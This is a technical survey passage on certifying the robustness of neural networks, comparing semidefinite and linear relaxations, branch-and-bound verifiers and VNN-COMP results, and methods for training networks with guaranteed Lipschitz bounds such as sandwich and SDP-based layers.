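The semidefinite program's advantage over the linear program grows with width. Suppose d ReLUs without biases take d inputs in [−1, 1], with random signs as weights, and we want to bound the sum of their outputs. Each neuron's input ranges from −d to d, so at x = 0 the triangle relaxation allows every output to be d/2, for a total of d²/2. The semidefinite program limits the sum of the neurons' squared inputs to ‖W‖²d, where ‖W‖ is about 2√d. The outputs then sum to at most about 2d√d, so the linear program's bound is looser by a factor of at least about √d/4. Raghunathan and colleagues prove a gap of this order for random networks.

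The gap grows with depth because loose intervals in one layer produce looser triangle relaxations in the next. In the DeepSDP experiments, the linear program's average bound was 1.6 times DeepSDP's with one hidden layer and nearly 14 times with five.

Since each relaxation is tighter in some cases, later work combines them. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) split the semidefinite program by layers and added linear cuts, extra inequalities that every real input satisfies, such as the triangles' top edges. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) built further cuts by multiplying linear constraints. For f, adding the top edges reduces the semidefinite range to the triangle's but no further, since the remaining slack comes from the relation between the two neurons. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) found that existing cuts brought little improvement.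 Its method repeatedly solves the program and adds a linear constraint that excludes the false optimum. The gap shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows, but each round requires solving another semidefinite program.

### The convex barrier

Better algorithms for the triangle relaxation cannot remove its slack. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that Fast-Lin, CROWN and many related methods relax each activation separately over an interval. None of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the best convex relaxation of each neuron. Salman and colleagues also proved that the dual problem has the same optimum, so solving it instead does not tighten the bounds.

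To measure this barrier, they solved the linear programs for every neuron of several networks, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The table shows upper bounds on the share of MNIST test images that are misclassified or open to attack. The networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The exact solver was limited to an hour per problem, so some of its results are ranges.

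| Training | ε | Exact solver | Best linear program | Fast propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| With a linear relaxation | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

Even the best linear program leaves a large gap on the first two networks. The gap is small on the third, so the barrier matters less to someone who can choose how to train the network.

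The barrier applies to relaxations that treat each ReLU as a function of only its summed input. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by relaxing each ReLU as a function of all the inputs that feed it, still one neuron at a time. On the box, this gives y₁ ≤ x₂ + 1 for the first neuron of q and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ for the second. These bounds add up to 2, the exact maximum, so a linear method beats the basic semidefinite program on this example. A neuron can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the paper's algorithms generate them as needed.

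Semidefinite relaxations are not subject to the barrier, but they are not always exact. Richard Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied the smallest change to an input that brings the output within distance r of a target. For one hidden layer, Zhang proved that the relaxation is exact under conditions that broadly require the network to be able to produce the target. With several layers, the relaxation is usually loose.

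A single ReLU shows both cases. The input starts at x = −1, and the target output is 1. For r = 0.5, the output must reach 0.5, so the input must change by at least 1.5. Zhang's condition puts this value of r exactly on the boundary of the loose range, which runs from 0.5 to 1. For r = 0.9, the smallest change is 1.1, but the relaxation certifies only 0.755.

Computation was the other obstacle. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) replaced the interior-point solver with a first-order method that uses only forward and backward passes through the network and whose memory grows linearly with the number of activations. On two networks trained without regard to verification, their method certified 88% of images on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1% and 6% for linear relaxations. According to *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), such solvers still become impractical above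 about 10,000 neurons.

### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues use semidefinite duality once, analytically, to derive a better constant term for backward propagation when the input set is a Euclidean ball. Their method does not require solving the large semidefinite program.

Ordinary propagation first encloses a ball of radius ρ in a box of half-width ρ. With n inputs, the corners of the box are √n · ρ from the centre, so the lines must hold at points far outside the ball. SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g that propagation has chosen and recomputes the constant h for the ball itself, so that

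cᵀReLU(x) ≥ gᵀx + h whenever ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ.

The S-procedure gives a short proof. For any λ > 0, the quantity (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖²) is nonnegative on the ball, so subtracting it from cᵀReLU(x) − gᵀx can only lower the value. What remains splits into one term per neuron. Apart from a shared constant, the term is aᵢt + λt²/2 at xᵢ = t ≥ 0, with aᵢ = cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, and bᵢt + λt²/2 at xᵢ = −t, with bᵢ = gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ. Its minimum is −φᵢ²/(2λ), where φᵢ = min(aᵢ, bᵢ, 0). Adding everything up gives

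h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ).

Each layer needs one new parameter, λ, whereas a full semidefinite program has about n² unknowns for a layer of n neurons. Gradient steps can tune λ together with the slopes α.

For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ‖φ‖. Propagation through the box gives −ρ times the sum of the |φᵢ|, which is larger in magnitude by a factor of at most √n. (One passage in the paper says "at least", but the theorem gives "at most".) The sum of n ReLUs on the unit ball attains this factor. Both methods give an upper bound with slope ½ in every coordinate, but the constant is n/2 for the box and √n/2 for the ball. For n = 100, the final bound is 55 for the box and 10 for the ball, and the true maximum is 10.

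In a deep network, each hidden layer needs its own ball. Its centre is the input the layer receives when the network runs on x̂, and its radius is ρ times the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. The paper's formula for the centre multiplies x̂ by these matrices but leaves out the ReLUs, which is wrong in general. For example, with two weights of 1 and x̂ = −1, the second neuron receives 0, but the formula gives −1.

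A ball can also be a loose fit for the set of hidden inputs. For f on [−1.5, 1.5], the hidden inputs (x + 1, x − 1) lie on a line segment, and the ball around it has radius 2.12. No linear bound that holds on this whole ball can prove an upper bound below 2.20, so the triangle's 2.083 is better. Chiu and colleagues describe extensions that replace the ball with an ellipsoid and intersect it with the box.

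The SDP-CROWN paper reports tests on 200 images per network. The table gives the percentage of images that each method verified, with the average time per image in brackets. The attack column gives an upper limit on the percentage that any correct method can verify. "Branching" is the best of three verifiers that extend α-CROWN by splitting the problem into cases.

| Network and radius | Attack | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | Branching | Norm product | LipSDP |
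|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 1.5 | 41 (173 s) | 29 | 30.5 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall, 0.3 | 84.5 | 81.5 (12 s) | 0 | 19.5 (248 s) | 77.5 | 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47 | 42.5 (10 s) | 24.5 | 36 (101 s) | 36.5 | 38.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge, 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 (73 s) | 2.5 | 6 (about 285 s) | 47.5 | too slow |

On ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, multiplying spectral norms takes about a second and verifies far more images than α-CROWN, with or without branching. The linear program with the best triangle relaxations also does poorly, verifying only 10% of the images on ConvSmall. Its input constraint was the exact ball, so the poor result comes from the intervals for the hidden neurons.

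On the small fully connected network, SDP-CROWN verified fewer images than branching did. A full semidefinite relaxation verified 53%, almost all the images that the attack failed to break, in about 0.3 hours per image. SDP-CROWN is therefore a compromise, and semidefinite programming itself can do much better where the computation is feasible.

The training of these networks also favours SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues retrained them all with a penalty on spectral norms, which keeps the balls in the hidden layers small and also explains why LipSDP improves so little on the norm product here. In an ordinary network whose norm product is in the thousands, the balls would grow quickly with depth, and the experiments do not show how much of SDP-CROWN's advantage would remain. Research on relaxations that are both tight and scalable continues, for example in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight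 and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026).

### Branching and the verification competition

For boxes, the leading approach is branch and bound, which applies a fast relaxation many times. It picks a ReLU that could be on or off, bounds the two cases separately, and repeats until the bounds are tight enough. For f on [−1.5, 1.5], one split on the second neuron is enough. If that neuron is off, then x ≤ 1 and f equals the first neuron's output, which lies in [0, 2]. If it is on, the first neuron is on too, and f = 2. This gives the exact range [0, 2] without any constraint on pairs of neurons.

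The verifier α,β-CROWN processes many such cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The α are the slopes of the lower lines, and the β are nonnegative weights on the conditions that define each case, such as x ≤ 1. The β enter the bound as weights do in the S-procedure. The number of cases can double with every undecided neuron, so the method depends on most neurons being decided early.

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on common hardware. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each wrong one, and the best tool on each benchmark receives a scaled score of 100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026)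 gives the 2026 results.

| Tool | Score in the regular track (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, with the maximum score of 600. Vibecheck, the runner-up in both tracks, is a verifier that its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It too combines linear relaxations with branching. None of the 13 tool descriptions mentions semidefinite programming.

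SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives a rough idea of how much branching helps. It runs an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, although part of the difference comes from benchmarks that SuperSimple could not handle.

Verification remains hard even with branching. On six image classifiers trained for certification, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the problems on one network. Another benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

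Most of the competition's benchmarks use boxes, so it provides little evidence about Euclidean balls. It also does not yet require proofs that a property holds, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Others can check a semidefinite certificate with one eigenvalue computation, whereas a proof by branching has to cover every case.

### Which relaxation suits which problem

Linear relaxations with branching are the first choice for boxes and the maximum norm at almost any network size. They handle convolutions, skip connections, transformers, and activations such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid. If branching runs out of time on a network of up to about a thousand neurons, a semidefinite program is worth trying, preferably with linear cuts and interval bounds on the hidden neurons.

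For Euclidean balls, the choice of method depends more on size. A full semidefinite relaxation is the most accurate option for small ReLU networks. SDP-CROWN suits ReLU networks with tens of thousands of neurons if their spectral norms are small. Branching works when the radius is small enough to leave few neurons undecided. A global Lipschitz bound is more practical for certifying many inputs quickly, because it only has to be computed once.

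The lifted relaxation and SDP-CROWN's formula both rely on properties of ReLU, whereas DeepSDP and linear relaxations also cover smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. DeepSDP has an advantage in control problems that involve ellipsoids or quadratic stability conditions, which fit directly into its matrix inequality. But the competition's control benchmarks, which have two to six inputs, show that linear methods can compete on control problems too, once the system's dynamics are written as part of the network.

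## Training networks that satisfy the inequality

LipSDP takes the weights as given and searches for the multiplier T. Training a network to keep its Lipschitz bound below a chosen value means searching for the weights too. Because T multiplies the weights, the matrix inequality is no longer linear in the unknowns. Some methods fix some of the unknowns at each step. Others compute the weights from a formula that always satisfies the inequality.

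### The product of T and the weights

For one hidden layer with slopes in [0, 1], M(ρ, T) contains the products TW⁰ and W¹ᵀW¹. A Schur complement removes W¹ᵀW¹ and gives the equivalent condition

```
[ −ρI     W⁰ᵀT    0   ]
[ TW⁰    −2T      W¹ᵀ ]  ⪯ 0
[ 0       W¹     −I   ]
```

TW⁰ remains, and a single neuron is enough to show the difficulty. For the network w · max(vx, 0), whose steepest slope is |vw|, the inequality with ρ = 1 reduces to

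t²v² + w² ≤ 2t.

For each t > 0, this describes an ellipse in the plane of weights (v, w). Together the ellipses fill the region |vw| ≤ 1, which is the correct set but isn't convex. The weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both give a slope of 1, while their midpoint (2.125, 2.125) gives about 4.5. Fixing t makes the problem convex but confines the weights to one ellipse.

Another option is to treat the product u = tv as the unknown. The condition u² + w² ≤ 2t is convex in (u, w, t), and the same substitution works for whole networks. But training must then satisfy a large matrix inequality at every step. According to *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023), the projections or barrier functions that enforce it become a bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons.

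### Alternating with a semidefinite program

Pauli and colleagues fixed T in their 2020 paper. They recommend training the network in the usual way first, running LipSDP on it and keeping the resulting T. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) then works with two copies of the weights, W and W̄, and repeats three steps:

1. Gradient descent on W lowers the training loss plus a penalty on the distance between W and W̄.
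2. A semidefinite program adjusts W̄ to lower ρ while staying close to W.
3. An update to the penalty terms pushes the two copies together.

A variant holds ρ at a chosen value instead of minimizing it. W̄ then satisfies the bound after every semidefinite step, even if the copies still differ. The method requires α = 0, because for α > 0 the term −2αβW⁰ᵀTW⁰ makes the constraint nonconvex in the weights. Because the training loss is not convex, there is no proof that the procedure converges.

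Pauli and colleagues tested it on tanh networks, with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) for comparison.

| Task | Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane, three classes | Ordinary | 88.7% | 242 | 13 s |
| Same | Weight decay | 86.1% | 69.5 | 17 s |
| Same | ADMM | 90.6% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.7% | 96.6 | 56 s |
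| Same | Weight decay | 90.6% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Same | ADMM | 96.5% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On MNIST, ADMM made the Lipschitz bound 11 times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy, but took 45 times as long as ordinary training. The network had only 50 hidden neurons, and a pooling layer had shrunk the images to 14 by 14 pixels. The comparison also didn't include a network trained with a penalty on the norm product, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement requires the matrix inequality.

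*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) avoids fixing T by splitting each activation into a straight line and a remainder, which is rescaled to have slopes in [−1, 1]. The paper's method, Lip-Loop, places no restriction on α, and its inequality is jointly linear in T⁻¹ and a set of transformed weights. The nonconvexity is now in the relation between the transformed weights and the original ones. For a single ReLU neuron, the transformed weights include vw/2. ADMM enforces this relation, so only the semidefinite step is convex, although the paper describes the whole framework as convex training.

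On MNIST, Lip-Loop reached a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 13.2 and 96.3% for the method of Pauli and colleagues. The semidefinite program still covers the whole network, and the computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

### Convex training of shallow networks

Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, make the training loss convex too. They train ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output to minimize squared error plus a multiple of ρ. Starting from a trained network, they fix the outgoing weights, T, and which neurons are on at each training point. Each neuron's output at a training point is then either zero or a linear function of its incoming weights, so the squared error is convex in those weights. Keeping each neuron on or off as before adds only linear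 inequalities, and the matrix inequality is linear because T is fixed.

A solver can solve this restricted problem exactly for the best incoming weights. The starting network satisfies all the constraints, so the solver's result is never worse than it. Running LipSDP on the result gives a new T, and repeating the two steps never increases the objective.

The procedure can still get stuck. For f(x) = max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0), the optimal multiplier is T = I. With T = I and outgoing weights (1, −1), the matrix inequality has a solution only if the two incoming weights are equal. LipSDP then returns T = I again, so in exact arithmetic the incoming weights stay equal. The function max(x + 1, 0) − max(0.5x − 1, 0) may fit the data better, and LipSDP certifies a bound of 1 for it with T = diag(1, 2), but the procedure can't reach it because its incoming weights, 1 and 0.5, differ.

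Yin and Lesage-Landry tested the convex method on regression tasks, using networks with 100 hidden neurons that had first been trained by stochastic gradient descent, adversarial training or ADMM. They measured error on clean inputs and under attacks of two sizes. On four datasets, the convex method had the lowest median error in all three settings for some or all of the starting networks. No competing method did so on any dataset.

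### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester give a formula that turns any parameter values into weights that satisfy the LipSDP inequality, so ordinary gradient descent can train the network without constraints or a semidefinite program.

The derivation is easiest to follow for one hidden layer with slopes in [0, 1] and ρ = 1. By a Schur complement, M(1, T) ⪯ 0 is equivalent to

2T − W¹ᵀW¹ − TW⁰W⁰ᵀT ⪰ 0.

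Now write T = Ψ², where Ψ is diagonal with positive entries, and rename the weights:

W⁰ = √2 Ψ⁻¹B, W¹ = √2 AᵀΨ.

For a given Ψ, any weights can be written in this way. Substituting them gives

2Ψ(I − AAᵀ − BBᵀ)Ψ ⪰ 0,

which holds exactly when AAᵀ + BBᵀ ⪯ I. The multiplier has dropped out of the condition. Choosing A and B so that AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I makes the layer

x ↦ √2 AᵀΨ φ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

1-Lipschitz (its Lipschitz constant is at most 1) for every b and every Ψ. Wang and Manchester call it a sandwich layer.

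Suitable matrices A and B come from the Cayley transform. Take any square matrix X and any matrix Y with the same number of columns, set Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, and let

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z), Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

Since Z + Zᵀ = 2YᵀY, we have (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY = (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z), and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I follows. With a single neuron, X cancels and the formulas become

a = (1 − y²)/(1 + y²), b = −2y/(1 + y²),

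which is a point on the unit circle. The weights (v, w) then lie on the boundary of the ellipse for t = ψ², and changing ψ moves them to another ellipse. Training can therefore reach any pair of nonzero weights with |vw| ≤ 1.

The small network f also has this form, with Ψ = I, B = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2 and A = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2. Its norm product is 2, but the construction guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

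Stacking sandwich layers gives an ordinary feed-forward network. If one layer has the matrices A and Ψ and the next has B′ and Ψ′, the weight matrix between their activations is

W = 2Ψ′⁻¹B′AᵀΨ.

Multiplying the input and the output by √L changes the guaranteed bound from 1 to L. Wang and Manchester prove that a network with slopes in [0, 1] satisfies the LipSDP inequality for the bound L, with positive weights in T, if and only if it can be written in this form. The form avoids the looseness that usually comes from bounding layers one by one, because it divides the network inside the weight matrices, between B′ and Aᵀ, and training can adjust where each division falls. It still excludes networks whose true Lipschitz constant is at most L but whose LipSDP bound exceeds L, such as the one-hidden-layer staircase of non-overlapping ramps.

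In one test, networks with eight hidden layers were trained to fit a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1. A good fit needs the steepest slope the bound allows. With a bound of 10, the steepest slope found in the sandwich network was 94% of the limit, compared with 65% for orthogonal layers and 48% for almost-orthogonal ones. With a bound of 1, the trained sandwich network had a norm product of about 66, well above the bound, as sandwich layers allow.

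The method requires computing a matrix inverse for each layer. For convolutions, Wang and Manchester treat images as if they wrapped around at the edges. A Fourier transform then splits the large inverse into many small ones, one for each frequency. Juston and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to residual networks, using an LDLᵀ factorization of the matrix to obtain weights that satisfy the inequality.

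### Several layers from one inequality

Researchers had designed many 1-Lipschitz layers without using LipSDP. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, showed that several of them are solutions of one matrix inequality,

WᵀW ⪯ Γ,

where Γ is diagonal with positive entries. Any solution gives two 1-Lipschitz layers, one linear and one residual:

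g(x) = WΓ^(−1/2)x + b and h(x) = x − 2WΓ⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b).

The residual layer requires slopes in [0, 1]. To prove that it is 1-Lipschitz, let Δz = WᵀΔx be the change in the neurons' inputs and Δy the change in their outputs. Then

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4ΔzᵀΓ⁻¹Δy + 4ΔyᵀΓ⁻¹WᵀWΓ⁻¹Δy.

Since WᵀW ⪯ Γ, the last term is at most 4ΔyᵀΓ⁻¹Δy, and so

‖Δh‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σᵢ Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ)/Γᵢᵢ ≤ ‖Δx‖²,

because the slope constraints make every term of the sum nonnegative. In LipSDP's terms, this certificate uses the multiplier T = 2Γ⁻¹.

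| Choice of Γ | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W‖²I | spectral normalization, W/‖W‖ | convex potential layer |
| I, with WᵀW = I | orthogonal layer | x − 2Wφ(Wᵀx + b) |
| row sums of the absolute values in WᵀW | almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | residual version of AOL |
| the same sums, with entry (i, j) multiplied by qⱼ/qᵢ | rescaled AOL | SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) |

The row sums work because 2|vᵢvⱼ| ≤ vᵢ² + vⱼ². Writing C for WᵀW, this gives

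vᵀCv ≤ Σᵢ vᵢ² Σⱼ |Cᵢⱼ|.

For W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), C has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). AOL therefore uses Γ = diag(2, 3), while spectral normalization uses about 2.62 for both neurons, and neither method is always better. SLL trains the positive numbers qᵢ along with the weights. In this example, q = (1, 1.618) makes both diagonal entries of its Γ about 2.62.

These formulas avoid semidefinite programs, and only spectral normalization and convex potential layers require computing a spectral norm. But the inequality covers one layer at a time, so the Lipschitz bound for a whole network is the product of its layers' bounds, each equal to 1. This product ignores how neighbouring layers interact.

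### Certified accuracy

The certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the margin certificate guarantees the same answer within that radius. SLL at first appeared to set a record, but Kai Hu and colleagues found a mistake in its code. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁶ to qᵢ in the ratio qⱼ/qᵢ, which makes Γ too small when qᵢ is tiny. With one neuron, W = 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is 1/2 instead of 1. The layer then computes x − 4 · max(x, 0), which has slope −3 for positive x, so it isn't 1-Lipschitz.

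Araujo and colleagues published corrected results, in which the certified accuracy of the largest SLL network on CIFAR-10 at radius 1 fell from 27.3% to about 21%. The table compares the corrected figures from one of their two fixes with those of other layers. Radii are Euclidean.

| Layer | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (SOC+) | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
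| Convex potential | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| Almost-orthogonal | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, corrected | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |

These figures date from 2023, so they are useful for comparing layers but not as current records. SLL leads narrowly at the smallest radius and AOL at the two larger ones. The networks differ in size and training, and the training loss alone can change the results considerably. Before the correction, changing one margin setting in the loss raised the largest SLL network's certified accuracy at radius 1 from 16.3% to 29.6% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6%.

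On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, Wang and Manchester's sandwich network with 39 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 24.7% at radius 36/255. The largest SLL network, with 1.1 billion parameters, had a certified accuracy of about 23%, as computed with the faulty code. On CIFAR-100, a sandwich network with 26 million parameters reached 35.3% at the same radius, compared with 34.8% for a corrected SLL network with 41 million and 36.7% for one with 236 million. The more complete description of the LipSDP networks thus seems to reduce the number of parameters needed, but it doesn't always give the highest certified accuracy.

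### Training against the norm product

The other approach accepts a loose bound and lets training reduce it. RS-LMI, the second method of ul Abdeen and colleagues, takes this approach, although they present it as a scalable form of LipSDP. They state that LipSDP splits into one condition per layer, τI − WᵀW ⪰ 0, and that the LipSDP bound equals the norm product. But for f, the norm product is twice the LipSDP bound.

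To save time, RS-LMI checks each condition only on a random subspace, which can miss the direction that a layer stretches most. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs but uses only one of them, with weight 10. On a random ten-dimensional subspace, the largest stretch is typically about 1 instead of 10. The penalty used in training is a slightly different condition, whose strictness depends on how the random matrix is scaled. The reported bounds should therefore not serve as certificates until someone recomputes the spectral norms, which takes little computation.

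The reported Lipschitz bound was 13.6 for a CIFAR-10 network with 83% accuracy and 65,464 for an ImageNet network with 63% accuracy. Even if the ImageNet bound is valid, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.0001.

Kuang and colleagues make a stronger case for using the norm product, K. They train networks with cosine and sine activations and add a penalty μK to the loss. They periodically multiply μ by K/L\*, where L\* is the target bound, so μ grows while K is above the target and shrinks once K is below it.

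Among MNIST classifiers trained for ten target bounds between 10 and 100, the cosine and sine networks had the lowest training loss at seven bounds, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. The table shows results for four of the ten bounds, along with ReLU networks trained with the same penalty.

| Bound | Sandwich | Convex potential | ReLU, norm product | Cosine and sine, norm product |
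|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

AOL had the highest loss at every bound, and SLL never had the lowest. At a bound of 100, AOL's loss was more than 200 times that of the sandwich network.

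The ReLU column is the best test of whether a tight bound still matters when a network is trained against the same bound used to evaluate it. At a bound of 10, the ReLU networks' loss is more than seven times that of the sandwich networks, and the ReLU networks do better only at the three largest bounds. Penalizing the norm product alone is therefore not enough, and much of the improvement at tight bounds comes from the new activation.

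Two simple functions suggest why. The small network f has a norm product of 2, but the same function can be written as

f(x) = 2 − max(2 − max(x + 1, 0), 0).

The weights are now 1, −1 and −1, so the norm product is 1. With enough layers, training against the norm product could find such a form and remove the looseness. But no ReLU network of any depth computes |x| with a norm product of 1. A ReLU network's slope at an input can be as large as its norm product only if no layer shrinks the change passing through it, so every ReLU must pass that change on unaltered. The slope at every such input is then the same product, Wˡ⋯W⁰, whereas |x| has slopes of both −1 and 1. LipSDP does certify a bound of 1 for max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), and the convex potential layer with W = 1 computes −|x|. A sine activation also avoids the problem, since sin x has a norm product of 1 and slopes of both signs.

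Kuang and colleagues also trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a learned norm. On MNIST, the cosine and sine networks had 12–24% lower reconstruction error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. Sandwich layers did worse than the linear method at every size, and the other layers at best matched it. ReLU networks trained against the norm product did not beat it either, which again suggests that the activation explains the improvement.

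The classification results are less informative about certification, because all the methods had a test accuracy between 98% and 99% at every bound and Kuang and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy. A small cross-entropy loss on one image corresponds to a margin of about −ln(loss), which allows a rough estimate of the certified radius. The best loss at a bound of 100 gives a margin of about 19 and a radius of 0.13, while the best loss at a bound of 10 gives a margin of 8 and a radius of 0.57. By this estimate, the certified radius is larger at the tight bounds, where convex potential layers had the lowest loss.
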